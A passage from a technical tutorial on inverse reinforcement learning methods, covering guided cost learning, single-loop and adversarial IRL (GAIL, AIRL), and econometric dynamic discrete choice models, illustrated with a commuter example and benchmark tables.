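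Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the method on a grid called Binaryworld, in which each cell is red or blue. A cell's reward is positive if exactly four of the nine cells in its 3×3 neighbourhood are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. The network learned this rule accurately, whereas the Gaussian-process method of Levine and colleagues needed many more demonstrations. The Gaussian process's kernel gives similar rewards to similar neighbourhoods, but in Binaryworld changing one cell can flip the sign of the reward. On Levine and colleagues' coloured-object grid, the Gaussian process did well with fewer demonstrations, and the network caught up with more.

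This flexibility is a problem when data are scarce. A network that takes minutes and tolls as inputs can reproduce the commuter's three percentages in infinitely many ways, and these can give completely different predictions for an express road that takes 15 minutes and charges three tolls.

### Estimating the normalising constant from samples

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, wanted to use neural rewards on a real robot with unknown dynamics. They worked with a cost $c_\theta$, which is minus the reward, and estimated the normalising constant $Z$ from $M$ sampled trajectories $\tau_j$. With $N$ demonstrations $\tau_i$, the loss is

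$$\frac1N\sum_i c_\theta(\tau_i)+\log\frac1M\sum_j\frac{e^{-c_\theta(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)},$$

where $q(\tau)$ is the probability of sampling $\tau$. Dividing by $q$ is importance sampling, which corrects for the fact that the sampler favours some trajectories over others.

The accuracy of the estimate of $Z$ depends heavily on the sampler. Under the commuter's fitted weights, the exponentiated rewards of her three routes are 0.078, 0.063 and 0.016, so $Z=0.156$. If we sample routes with the probabilities the model predicts, every sample gives an estimate of exactly 0.156. But most samples give 0.016 if we sample the scenic road 98% of the time, and twenty samples will miss both other roads about two times in three. The best sampler is therefore the policy that the inner loop would have computed.

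Guided cost learning approaches that policy gradually:

1. Run the current policy for a few trials and add the trajectories to a pool.
2. Update the cost network using the pool and the demonstrations.
3. Improve the policy a little under the new cost, with a limit on its KL divergence from the old one, and return to step 1.

Finn and colleagues also penalised costs that change abruptly along a trajectory, and costs that do not fall steadily as a demonstration proceeds. The second penalty assumes that the task is to make progress towards a goal.

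"Guided Cost Learning" tested its method on a PR2, a two-armed research robot. The robot had to place a plate gently in a dish rack in one task and pour almonds into a cup that it could locate only by camera in the other. People gave 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task by moving the arm by hand. The comparison method, relative entropy IRL, used a fixed sampler.

| Task and cost function | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning | New policy trained on the finished cost |
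|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Almonds, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Almonds, quadratic cost | 0% | 0% | – |

A cost that Finn and colleagues wrote by hand for the plate task made the robot move so aggressively that it cracked a plate. The learned cost clearly helped there, but the 34% reflects a weakness in the pouring cost, which was accurate only near the trajectories the policy had sampled. A policy trained on it for a new cup position usually failed. Finn and colleagues suggest keeping the policy and discarding the cost in such cases, which leaves the robot with a working policy but gives up most of the reasons for inferring a reward.

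### One policy step for each reward step

In *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022), Zeng, Garcia and colleagues proved that alternating small policy and reward updates can work. Their algorithm evaluates the current policy under the current reward and makes one softmax improvement to it. It then samples one trajectory from the new policy and one from the demonstrations, and moves the reward parameters along the difference between the two trajectories' reward gradients.

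The danger is that the reward changes faster than the policy can follow. Let $e_k$ be the largest gap between the soft Q-values of the current policy and those of the best policy for the current reward. Zeng and colleagues show that

$$e_k\le\gamma e_{k-1}+2L\lVert\theta_k-\theta_{k-1}\rVert,$$

where $L$ measures how sensitive the soft Q-values are to the reward parameters. If every reward step has length $d$, the bound on the gap settles at $2Ld/(1-\gamma)$, or $200Ld$ at a discount of 0.99. Problems with long horizons therefore need small reward steps. With steps proportional to $1/\sqrt K$ in a run of $K$ iterations, the average policy error and the average squared gradient both shrink like $1/\sqrt K$.

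This guarantees only that the algorithm approaches a point where the gradient is zero, which may not be the best reward unless the reward is linear. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) extends the theory to neural rewards, but only for very wide networks. Zeng and colleagues' proof also assumes that each policy is evaluated exactly, which takes a lot of computation. In practice, they instead run a few updates of soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns soft Q-values from experience.

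Each method learned from a single demonstration of each of five locomotion tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The single-loop method, with a reward on states and actions, reached 80% to 98% of the demonstrator's score. Behavioural cloning never exceeded 13%.

### Starting from the demonstrator's states

The single-loop method still has to explore. If a task has two actions at each of 30 steps and only one sequence of actions earns the reward, there are about a billion sequences, and a learner that always starts from the beginning may have to try a large share of them. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) proved that standard IRL can need a number of interactions proportional to $|A|^T$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $T$ is the number of steps, to reduce the gap between the learner's return and the demonstrator's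 to half the maximum value.

The demonstrations show which states are worth visiting. Swamy and colleagues therefore start the learner in the demonstrator's state at the last step, where it has only two actions to compare. The learner then moves back one step at a time until it reaches the start, each time choosing the action that works best given the policy already learned for later steps. Up to a logarithmic factor, the number of interactions at each step grows with $T^3|A|^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error.

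This can reduce the learner's accuracy, because it practises in the demonstrator's states and may not learn what to do after its own mistakes. In the worst case, an average training error of $\bar\varepsilon$ over $T$ steps reduces the return by $\bar\varepsilon T^2$, compared with $\bar\varepsilon T$ for standard IRL. For an error of 0.001 over 100 steps, those bounds are 10 and 0.1.

The practical algorithm, FILTER, mixes the two kinds of start. In tests with 25 demonstrations per task, on walking robots and on a four-legged robot in large mazes, it learned faster than the same method without resets in four of five environments. Starting half the runs from demonstrated states worked best for walking, while starting all of them there worked best in the mazes. This fits the theory, since exploration is the main difficulty in a maze.

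Resets need a simulator that can start in any state. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a real robot often can't be reset this way, and proposes pessimistic Q-values that discourage the learner from leaving the demonstrator's states. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) notes that practising from the demonstrator's states may be useless if no policy available to the learner can do what the demonstrator did. It recommends a wider set of starting states that covers those the best achievable policy would visit.

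*Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) avoids resets by fitting the Q-function to a mixture of the learner's own experience and the demonstrations. The algorithm, HyPE, can then learn the value of the demonstrator's states before the learner reaches them, though the learner must still act in the environment.

### Reading the reward off a Q-function

*IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) removes the inner loop altogether by learning a soft Q-function instead of a reward. The softmax of $Q$ gives the policy, and rearranging the soft Bellman equation, with $V$ for the soft value, gives the reward:

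$$r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')].$$

The policy is optimal for this reward by construction, so the method needs no separate planning step. Apart from a regulariser, it maximises the average discounted total of $r_Q$ along the demonstrations minus the average of $V$ at the starting states. Garg and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, each reward corresponds to exactly one soft Q-function, which justifies searching over Q-functions.

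Q-values combine what the agent wants with how the environment works, so a reward computed from them can fail when the environment changes. Suppose the commuter comes to a roundabout where the left exit leads to the motorway and the right exit to the back road. She turns left five times for every four times she turns right, so the fitted Q-value for left is 0.22 higher. She has no further choices after that, so the data don't determine the Q-values on the two roads. If both are zero, the formula assigns the whole 0.22 to turning left. If roadworks then swap the exits, an agent with this reward still prefers left and takes the back road on 56% of trips, whereas the commuter would take it on 44%.

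Zeng and colleagues ran a test of this kind, learning rewards from a simulated four-legged robot and using them to train a disabled version of it. Training on the true reward scored 320, compared with 188 for the single-loop reward and $-1$ for the IQ-Learn reward. The single-loop reward in this test depended only on the state, so it couldn't reward an action such as turning left. Part of its advantage may come from that restriction, because an explicit reward on states and actions can also lead to the roundabout mistake.

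Successor features offer another way to separate preferences from dynamics. A policy's successor features $\psi(s,a)$ are the expected discounted sums of features after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. They satisfy the Bellman equation $\psi(s,a)=\phi(s,a)+\gamma\mathbb{E}[\psi(s',a')]$, and for a reward $w\cdot\phi$ the Q-value is $w\cdot\psi(s,a)$. As long as the policy stays the same, computing the Q-value for new weights therefore takes one dot product per action. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that trains a policy to match the demonstrator's successor features directly. Like Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, this method is designed for performance and doesn't identify the demonstrator's reward. The successor features also have to be relearned if the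 dynamics change.

### Limiting each change to the reward

Chen and colleagues' own method, published in September 2025, addresses the stability of single-loop training. Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the log-likelihood of the demonstrations. With the policy held fixed, an approximation $\ell_{\text{old}}(\theta)$ is easy to compute: it is the demonstrator's return under the new reward minus the old policy's return. They prove that

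$$\ell(\theta)\ge\ell_{\text{old}}(\theta)-C\max_{s,a}\big|r_\theta(s,a)-r_{\text{old}}(s,a)\big|,$$

with equality at the old parameters. Choosing the $\theta$ that maximises the right-hand side can therefore never lower the likelihood, provided that the policy is exactly optimal for each reward.

The constant $C$ makes this guarantee much weaker than it sounds. For 4 actions, a discount of 0.99 and rewards between $-1$ and 1, the paper's formula gives $C$ as about 2.7 billion. Changing every reward by at most $\varepsilon$ can raise $\ell_{\text{old}}$ by no more than $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $200\varepsilon$ here. The penalty exceeds the gain for any change and at any discount, so leaving the reward unchanged maximises the bound.

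Chen and colleagues acknowledge that $C$ is often too large. Their practical algorithm, PIRO, uses a much smaller penalty and adjusts it after each round, raising it when the reward has changed by more than a target amount and lowering it when the reward has changed by less. It also takes several policy steps and several reward steps per round. The guarantee does not apply to PIRO, so the evidence for it is experimental. Chen and colleagues compared it with earlier methods using a single demonstration per task and averaged the scores over five runs.

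| Task | Demonstrator | FILTER | HyPE | IQ-Learn | Single-loop | PIRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,926 | −376 | 2,801 | 3,590 | 5,383 | 5,967 |
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 292 | 718 | 1,848 | 5,573 | 5,955 |
| Walker | 5,525 | 78 | 1,479 | 3,023 | 4,795 | 5,644 |
| Hopper | 3,633 | 37 | 2,594 | 3,425 | 3,316 | 3,362 |
| Half-Cheetah | 12,266 | 0.3 | 6,473 | 3,826 | 11,873 | 12,587 |
| Ant in a large maze | 11.5 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 8.8 |

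PIRO outperformed the single-loop method by a modest margin on the locomotion tasks and a large one in the maze. PIRO took 96 to 178 seconds per iteration, about the same as the single-loop method, while IQ-Learn took 7 to 57.

The scores for rival methods warrant caution. f-IRL, which fits a reward to the demonstrator's state visits, scored 4,572 on Ant in Zeng and colleagues' experiments but 980 in these experiments, although both teams used one demonstration and the demonstrator's score was the same. Zeng and colleagues couldn't reproduce IQ-Learn's published results on two tasks, so they reported the published figures instead. FILTER's poor scores come from a harder setting than its own tests, which supplied 25 demonstrations. The single-loop method is the only one in the table that did well in both teams' experiments.

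### What training curves show

The learned reward keeps changing during training, so the learner's return under it is a poor measure of progress. It is better to plot the true score if there is one, or otherwise the gap between the demonstrator's features and the policy's.

If the loss falls without limit while behaviour stays the same, the sampler is probably missing trajectories that contribute heavily to $Z$. Finn and colleagues often saw this with small batches. The network could keep lowering the cost of the demonstrations because no sample resembled them closely enough to raise the estimate of $Z$. Adding the demonstrations to the samples fixed the problem.

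If the score climbs and then collapses, or swings up and down, the reward is probably changing faster than the policy can follow, and smaller reward steps or more policy steps may help. If the score stays low throughout training, the problem is probably poor exploration, particularly in mazes, and adjusting the reward's step size will do little to help. Zeng and colleagues suspected that IQ-Learn's instability came from inaccurate Q-values.

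The learning curve doesn't show whether a reward works only near the current policy. Guided cost learning's pouring policy looked successful until Finn and colleagues trained a new policy on the learned cost function. This test takes one more reinforcement learning run and is worth doing before reusing a reward.

### Which method to use

- With known transitions and a fast planner, keep the exact inner loop and use maximum entropy IRL, with a neural reward if linear features are inadequate. Its errors are the easiest to diagnose.
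- With a simulator that can start from any state, mix ordinary starts with starts from the demonstrations, and use more of the latter when exploration is hard.
- With a simulator or robot that can only start normally, try the single-loop method first. PIRO is worth trying if training is unstable, and HyPE if exploration is the obstacle.
- With neither a planner nor a simulator, IQ-Learn can estimate its objective from recorded transitions alone. It is a reasonable way to get a policy for the same environment, but its reward is a risky basis for predicting behaviour in a different one.

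If the reward has to transfer, an explicit reward that depends only on the state is safer when the task allows one. The commuter's task does, because her costs depend on the roads she drives on, not on the turns that lead to them.

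## Adversarial methods: training a reward against a policy

Single-loop methods alternate small updates to a reward and a policy. Adversarial methods do this too, but they treat the two as opponents in a game. The reward player looks for a reward under which the demonstrator outscores the learner by as much as possible, and the policy player changes the learner's behaviour to close the gap. With $\pi_E$ for the demonstrator's policy and $H$ for causal entropy, the game is

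$$\min_\pi\max_r\;\big[J_r(\pi_E)-J_r(\pi)-\psi(r)\big]-H(\pi).$$

The regulariser $\psi(r)$ makes some rewards costlier than others, which limits their scale.

### From regularised IRL to a classifier

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked what policy results from inferring a reward with the regulariser $\psi$ and then training on that reward. A policy's return is linear in its occupancy measure, so the gap in the game equals $\sum_{s,a}(\rho_E-\rho_\pi)\,r$. The game is convex in the occupancy measure and concave in the reward, so its value is the same whichever player moves first. The two steps together therefore solve a single problem:

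$$\min_\pi\;\psi^*(\rho_E-\rho_\pi)-H(\pi),\qquad\psi^*(x)=\max_r\Big[\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)-\psi(r)\Big].$$

The function $\psi^*$ measures how far the learner's occupancy measure is from the demonstrator's, and the choice of $\psi$ determines the method. If $\psi$ is constant, the two measures must match exactly, so when there are few demonstrations, the learner must avoid every state-action pair missing from them. If $\psi$ allows only linear rewards with bounded weights, the method is Abbeel and Ng's feature matching.

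Ho and Ermon's own choice allows any positive reward and charges the average of $r-\log(1-e^{-r})$ over the demonstrator's state-action pairs. For each pair, the reward player then maximises $\rho_E\log(1-e^{-r})-\rho_\pi r$. Writing $D=1-e^{-r}$ turns this into $\rho_E\log D+\rho_\pi\log(1-D)$, which is the objective of a classifier that estimates the probability $D$ that a pair came from the demonstrator. The result is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL):

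$$\min_\pi\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log D(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log(1-D(s,a))]-\lambda H(\pi).$$

Ho and Ermon use costs instead of rewards and swap the class labels. The best classifier is $D=\rho_E/(\rho_E+\rho_\pi)$. Against this classifier, and apart from the entropy term, the policy minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the sum of the KL divergences of the two occupancy measures from their average.

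The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its state-action pairs.
2. Take a gradient step that makes the classifier, called the discriminator, better at telling these pairs from the demonstrations.
3. Improve the policy with the reward $-\log(1-D)$, using trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far the policy can move in one step.

Suppose the learner starts by choosing among the commuter's routes at random. The best discriminator gives a motorway trip a 60% chance of being hers, a back-road trip 55% and a scenic trip 23%. The corresponding rewards are 0.92, 0.79 and 0.26, so the learner shifts towards the motorway.

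### GAIL against behavioural cloning

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. They trained the demonstrators on each task's true score and recorded demonstrations of about 50 steps.

| Task | Demonstrations | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Hopper | 25 | 3,384 | 3,561 | 3,571 |
| Half-Cheetah | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
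| Half-Cheetah | 25 | 3,719 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Ant | 25 | 3,236 | 4,133 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
| Reacher | 4 | −11.0 | −67.2 | −4.1 |
| Reacher | 18 | −4.8 | −8.3 | −4.1 |

GAIL needed far fewer demonstrations than cloning on the walking and running tasks. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) suggests that this is because cloning matches only the demonstrator's actions, while adversarial methods also match the distribution of states and so correct a learner that drifts into states the demonstrator never visited. But GAIL used 25 million simulated steps on Hopper and 75 million on Humanoid, about as many as it took to train the demonstrators, whereas cloning used none.

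On Reacher, a short task in which an arm reaches for a target, cloning instead outperformed GAIL. With four demonstrations, GAIL scored below a random policy's −43.2. A small entropy bonus raised its score to −32.4, still far below cloning's.

### Why GAIL leaves no reward to keep

When the learner reproduces the commuter's 50%, 40% and 10%, the best discriminator outputs one half for every route, so every route earns the same reward, $\log 2\approx0.69$. A new agent trained on this reward would have no reason to prefer any route. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) give this as the reason the discriminator is unsuitable as a reward. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) likewise does not count GAIL as fully an IRL method.

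An entropy bonus preserves only a little information about the reward. With $\lambda=0.001$, the motorway's reward exceeds the scenic road's by about 0.0016, which would probably be much smaller than the discriminator's errors.

### Putting the policy's probabilities into the discriminator

GAIL borrows its structure from generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, one network generates images or other data, and a second learns to tell them from real examples. The generator usually can't compute the probability of its own output, but a policy can. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, used this fact to build a different discriminator. For a trajectory $\tau$ with total reward $R_\theta(\tau)$ and probability $q(\tau)$ under the policy, it is

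$$D_\theta(\tau)=\frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau)}/Z}{e^{R_\theta(\tau)}/Z+q(\tau)}.$$

They proved that the $Z$ that minimises the classification loss is an importance-sampling estimate of the normalising constant, computed from an equal mixture of demonstrations and policy samples. At that $Z$, the gradient for $\theta$ equals the maximum entropy gradient, and the policy's objective is expected reward plus entropy. Training this GAN is therefore the same as running guided cost learning with demonstrations added to the samples.

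The discriminator still outputs one half at the solution, but its formula contains the reward. An output of one half requires $e^{R}/Z$ to equal the policy's own probability, so for the commuter $R-\log Z$ must be $\log0.5$, $\log0.4$ and $\log0.1$. Her fitted weights give these values, with rewards of −2.55, −2.77 and −4.16 and $\log Z=-1.86$.

Since the policy's probabilities are known, one could also fit the policy by maximum likelihood, which is behavioural cloning. Finn and colleagues argue that the adversarial route does better when the policy is too simple to copy all the demonstrated behaviour. If some demonstrators pass a tree on the left and others on the right, a simple cloned policy may spread its steering over the middle and hit the tree. A flexible reward can penalise the middle, and a policy trained on that reward will tend to choose one side. The paper supports this argument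 with earlier IRL results and has no experiments of its own.

### Separating reward from shaping

Fu and colleagues implemented the trajectory-level discriminator and found it ineffective on every benchmark except the simplest, a pendulum. Their own method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), classifies single steps:

$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')}+\pi(a\mid s)},\qquad f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

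The policy's reward is $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f-\log\pi(a\mid s)$, or $f$ plus an entropy bonus.

AIRL splits $f$ into $g$ and $h$ to help the learned reward transfer to other environments. If $f$ could be any function of state and action, the solution would be $f=\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$. This is the demonstrator's advantage function, the soft Q-value of an action minus the soft value of the state. It is a valid reward in the original environment, but it only encodes her behavior there. If roadworks swapped the exits at the commuter's roundabout, it would fail in the same way as the IQ-Learn reward. The term $h$ is meant to absorb the potential shaping, and the user keeps only $g$.

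Fu and colleagues proved that $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant, and $h$ the optimal value function plus a constant, under four conditions:

- Transitions are deterministic.
- The true reward depends only on the current state, and so does $g$.
- The environment links all states. Two states are linked if some state can reach both in one step, and links pass along chains.
- Training finds the optimal $f$.

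The proof is short. With deterministic transitions the advantage is $r(s)+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$. Setting this equal to $f$ and rearranging gives

$$\gamma\big[h(s')-V(s')\big]=h(s)-V(s)+r(s)-g(s).$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $s'$, so $h-V$ must be the same at every state that $s$ can reach in one step. Because the states are linked, this extends to all of them, so $h-V$ is constant, and therefore so is $g-r$. The theorem is consistent with Skalse's result that behaviour leaves potential shaping undetermined. The theorem removes this ambiguity by assuming that the reward depends only on the state, since in a linked environment any shaping other than a constant would make the reward depend on more than the state.

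Linking can fail in ordinary problems. Suppose the commuter repeatedly drives from a junction to one of two roads and then back to the junction. The junction leads to both roads, but no state leads to both a road and the junction. With $\gamma$ close to 1, subtracting 1 from the junction's reward and adding 1 to each road's barely changes her behaviour. The altered reward still compares the two roads correctly, so it still works if the exits are swapped. But if she could now wait at the junction for traffic to clear, it would give the wrong reward for waiting.

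### The transfer tests

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on random MDPs with 16 states, only one of which had a reward. State-only AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant, even though the theorem does not cover random transitions. A version whose reward depended on both states and actions recovered the advantage instead. When the transition probabilities changed, an agent trained on that advantage did only slightly better than chance.

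In the second test, a point agent had to reach a goal in a maze whose wall moved after the reward was learned. Only the state-only version reached the goal consistently. With rewards on states and actions, the agent took the old path, which the wall now blocked.

The third test used a simulated four-legged "ant". Fu and colleagues learned a reward from a healthy ant, then disabled and shrank its two front legs and trained a new policy on the learned reward.

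| Method | Score on the disabled ant |
|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Trajectory-level discriminator, state-only reward | −43.4 |
| Trajectory-level discriminator, state-action reward | −44.8 |
| GAIL's policy, reused unchanged | −58.8 |

The AIRL ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, which the healthy ant never did, so some knowledge of the goal transferred. It earned only 41% of the return of an ant trained on the true reward. The comparison with the trajectory-level method is also uneven, because AIRL's $g$ was linear while the other method used a two-layer network. Comparing AIRL's own two versions is fairer, and there too the ant moved forwards only with the state-only version.

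Restricting the reward to states hurts performance when the environment stays the same. With 50 demonstrations on Half-Cheetah, state-only AIRL scored 892, compared with 1,840 for AIRL with a state-action reward, 1,643 for GAIL and 1,811 for the demonstrator. The true score in this task penalizes effort, which depends on the action, so a reward that depends only on states can't fully express it.

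### When the split fails

The theorem does not apply if the true reward depends on actions. A state-only $g$ cannot represent such a reward, and a $g$ that depends on actions can again fit the advantage instead of the reward.

Random transitions cause a different problem. If an action can lead to either state $x$ or state $y$, the chances are the same for the demonstrator and the learner. The outcome therefore doesn't help identify which of them acted, and the best $f$ is the same for $x$ and $y$. But the split makes $f$ differ between them by $\gamma[h(x)-h(y)]$, so $h$ can match the value function only if $x$ and $y$ are equally valuable. Fu and colleagues describe $f$ in this setting as a single-sample estimate of the advantage.

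Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite three studies from 2020 and 2022 that found poor transfer with AIRL in some settings and attributed it to the linking condition or unclear steps in the proof. Zhang and colleagues argue that the framework is sound and that the reinforcement learning algorithm inside it causes the problem. They replace the linking condition with the requirement that $P-I$ have rank $N-1$, where $P$ is the matrix of state-to-state transition probabilities under the demonstrator's policy and $N$ is the number of states. They show that large random matrices almost always meet this requirement.

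The rank condition does not guarantee that the reward can be identified from behaviour. It holds whenever the demonstrator's policy can eventually lead from any state to any other, even if each state has only one action and behaviour therefore contains no information about the reward. The proof averages the shaping equation over the demonstrator's actions, which drops the requirement that the equation hold for each action separately.

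One study recommends learning the reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses only fresh trials from the current policy, and then retraining with soft actor-critic, which also reuses old trials. It reports significantly better transfer on altered mazes and on two simulated ants, one disabled and one with legs twice as long. The case for this advice rests on these experiments, because the study's explanation is less convincing. It relies on the variance of importance weights, which standard soft actor-critic does not use. A low transfer score can also come from the retraining rather than the reward. Where a true reward exists, training the same algorithm on it can show which is responsible.

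### Other divergences

Ho and Ermon showed that other classification losses lead to other f-divergences, a family that includes the Jensen–Shannon and KL divergences. The choice of loss matters most for rare behaviour. Suppose a learner never takes the scenic road and splits its trips five to four between the other two. The KL divergence of the commuter's choices from the learner's is infinite, because she sometimes took a road that the learner never takes. The reverse KL divergence is only 0.11, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence as Ho and Ermon define it is 0.07.

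*f-IRL* (2020) describes a method that differentiates such a divergence between the demonstrator's and learner's state distributions with respect to the reward's parameters. It produces a fixed reward function that the user can keep, and it also accepts a target distribution specified by hand in place of demonstrations. Chen and colleagues show that, for the KL divergence and state-only rewards, the method's gradient is proportional to the maximum-likelihood gradient, so they class it as non-adversarial. Matching state distributions does not guarantee matching behaviour, because two different policies can visit the same states equally often.

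### Stability since 2021

In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) varied more than 50 design choices across more than 500,000 trained agents. Many results confirmed common practice, and some contradicted earlier papers. They also found that demonstrations from trained agents are a poor proxy for human ones, so an algorithm tuned on agent demonstrations may do badly on human demonstrations. The control benchmarks for GAIL and AIRL all used trained agents as demonstrators.

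Some newer work drops adversarial training. Chen and colleagues (2025) attribute its instability to brittle approximations and sensitivity to settings, and maximise likelihood instead. The difference is smaller than it may appear, because the reward gradient in both cases compares the demonstrator's behaviour with the learner's. There has been less progress on transfer. Rawat and Rust (2026) list adversarial methods among the scalable ones but still treat identifying rewards as a basic challenge. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) still presents GAIL as a way to match occupancy measures, which describe behaviour rather than rewards.

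### Symptoms of failure

A discriminator that is almost always right gives the policy little to learn from. If it assigns one of the learner's actions a probability $D$ of 0.001 of coming from the expert and another 0.0001, GAIL's rewards for them differ by only 0.0009. AIRL's rewards, $\log D-\log(1-D)$, differ by 2.3, so they saturate less easily. Training the discriminator less often or making it smaller can help. Ho and Ermon suggest starting the policy from behavioural cloning to speed up learning, which also makes the learner harder to distinguish from the expert at the start.

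A reward that keeps changing after the policy has settled is fitting noise. The discriminator is no longer trained on the mistakes of earlier policies, so the reward for those mistakes is no longer constrained. Fu and colleagues call this forgetting and found that it makes it hard to train a new policy from scratch on the final reward. They reduced it by keeping samples from the previous 20 iterations as negative examples.

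Survival bias appears when episodes can end early and the reward has only one sign. GAIL's reward is always positive, so longer episodes accumulate more of it. With $D$ at one half and a discount of 0.99, a demonstrator who finishes a task in 20 steps collects 12.6, while an agent that never finishes could collect up to 69. Never finishing yields more reward unless the discriminator gives the agent's steps less than a 12% chance of being the demonstrator's. In Hopper, where an episode ends when the robot falls, the same bias helps, and some of GAIL's score there may come from it. Using $\log D$ as the reward reverses the bias, because every step then has a negative reward and ending the episode early reduces the total penalty.

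AIRL's reward can take either sign, but the constant in its theorem causes the same problem. Adding 1 to the reward at every step is harmless only if the agent cannot affect the number of steps. One remedy is to treat the end of an episode as a state with its own learned reward. Econometricians instead fix the reward of one known option, which removes the constant.

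## Learning from a fixed dataset, in machine learning and in econometrics

Adversarial methods, like most earlier ones, let the learner act and observe the results. Often that isn't possible. A hospital, for example, can't try out treatments to test a guess about what its doctors value. In such cases the analyst has only a fixed set of records, each giving a state, an action and the next state. Machine learning researchers call this the offline setting. Economists have nearly always worked in it, using models they call dynamic discrete choice.

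### Replacing bus engines

The standard example is John Rust's *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987). Harold Zurcher managed maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, and decided each month whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. Running costs rise with mileage, while a replacement costs a large fixed sum and resets the mileage to zero. Rust had ten years of monthly records for 104 buses.

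Zurcher did not replace every engine at the same mileage, as an optimal manager would if only mileage mattered. Rust therefore added a term $\varepsilon(a)$ to each action's reward that the manager observes but the analyst does not. It could reflect, for example, a mechanic's report of an odd noise. Each month's terms are new, independent draws from a type I extreme value distribution with mean zero.

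Rust estimated the costs with a nested fixed-point algorithm. An outer loop proposes running and replacement costs. For each proposal, an inner loop solves the manager's planning problem, which gives the probability of replacement at each mileage. These probabilities determine the likelihood of the records. A model in which the manager weighs future costs fitted the records better than one in which the manager considers only the current month. Rust then used the fitted model to predict how many engines Zurcher would replace at other prices.

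In a smaller version of this problem, an engine is either new or worn. Running it for a month costs 0 if it is new and 1 if it is worn, and replacing it costs 2. If the manager keeps an engine, it is worn the next month, and if the manager replaces it, the next month's engine is new. The discount factor is 0.9. A manager with these costs replaces 20.3% of new engines and 40.9% of worn ones.

### One formula, two readings

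The extreme value distribution is convenient because the expected value of the best option has a simple form:

$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\Big[\max_a\big(Q(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)\big)\Big]=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}.$$

Putting this into the ordinary Bellman equation gives the soft Bellman equation, and the choice probabilities follow a softmax. Rust's model and maximum causal entropy therefore predict the same behaviour from the same reward. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) calls this equivalence a folk theorem.

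The entropy bonus corresponds to the average unseen term in the economists' version. When the agent chooses $a$, the unseen term $\varepsilon(a)$ averages $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$, and averaging this over her choices gives the entropy of her policy. Rawat and Rust prefer the economists' interpretation because they see no reason for people to care how random their policies are.

The two readings can lead to opposite conclusions about what is good for her, even with the same fitted weights. Suppose the council closes the commuter's scenic road. If she took it for reasons the analyst couldn't see, the closure lowers her reward by $-\log 0.9\approx0.11$ units per trip, the equivalent of 1.1 minutes of driving. If she took it by mistake, the closure moves her onto better roads and saves her the equivalent of 1.6 minutes.

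### Values from choice frequencies

Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, found a way to avoid solving the model again for every proposed reward. Under softmax choice,

$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a'\mid s)}=Q(s,a)-Q(s,a'),$$

so the frequencies of choices reveal differences in value directly. For the commuter, the motorway is worth $\ln(0.5/0.4)=0.22$ more than the back road, which is worth $\ln(0.4/0.1)=1.39$ more than the scenic road. In a sequential problem, these differences include everything the demonstrator expects to happen later.

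The remaining task is to separate the immediate reward from future rewards. Hotz and Miller use the demonstrator's recorded behaviour to predict her future behaviour. For a reward $\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$, the steps are as follows.

1. Estimate the choice probabilities $\hat\pi$ and the transition probabilities from the records.
2. Compute $\psi(s,a)$, the successor features of $\hat\pi$.
3. Compute $e(s,a)$, the expected discounted sum of $-\log\hat\pi$ over all later choices, which is the average contribution of the unseen terms.
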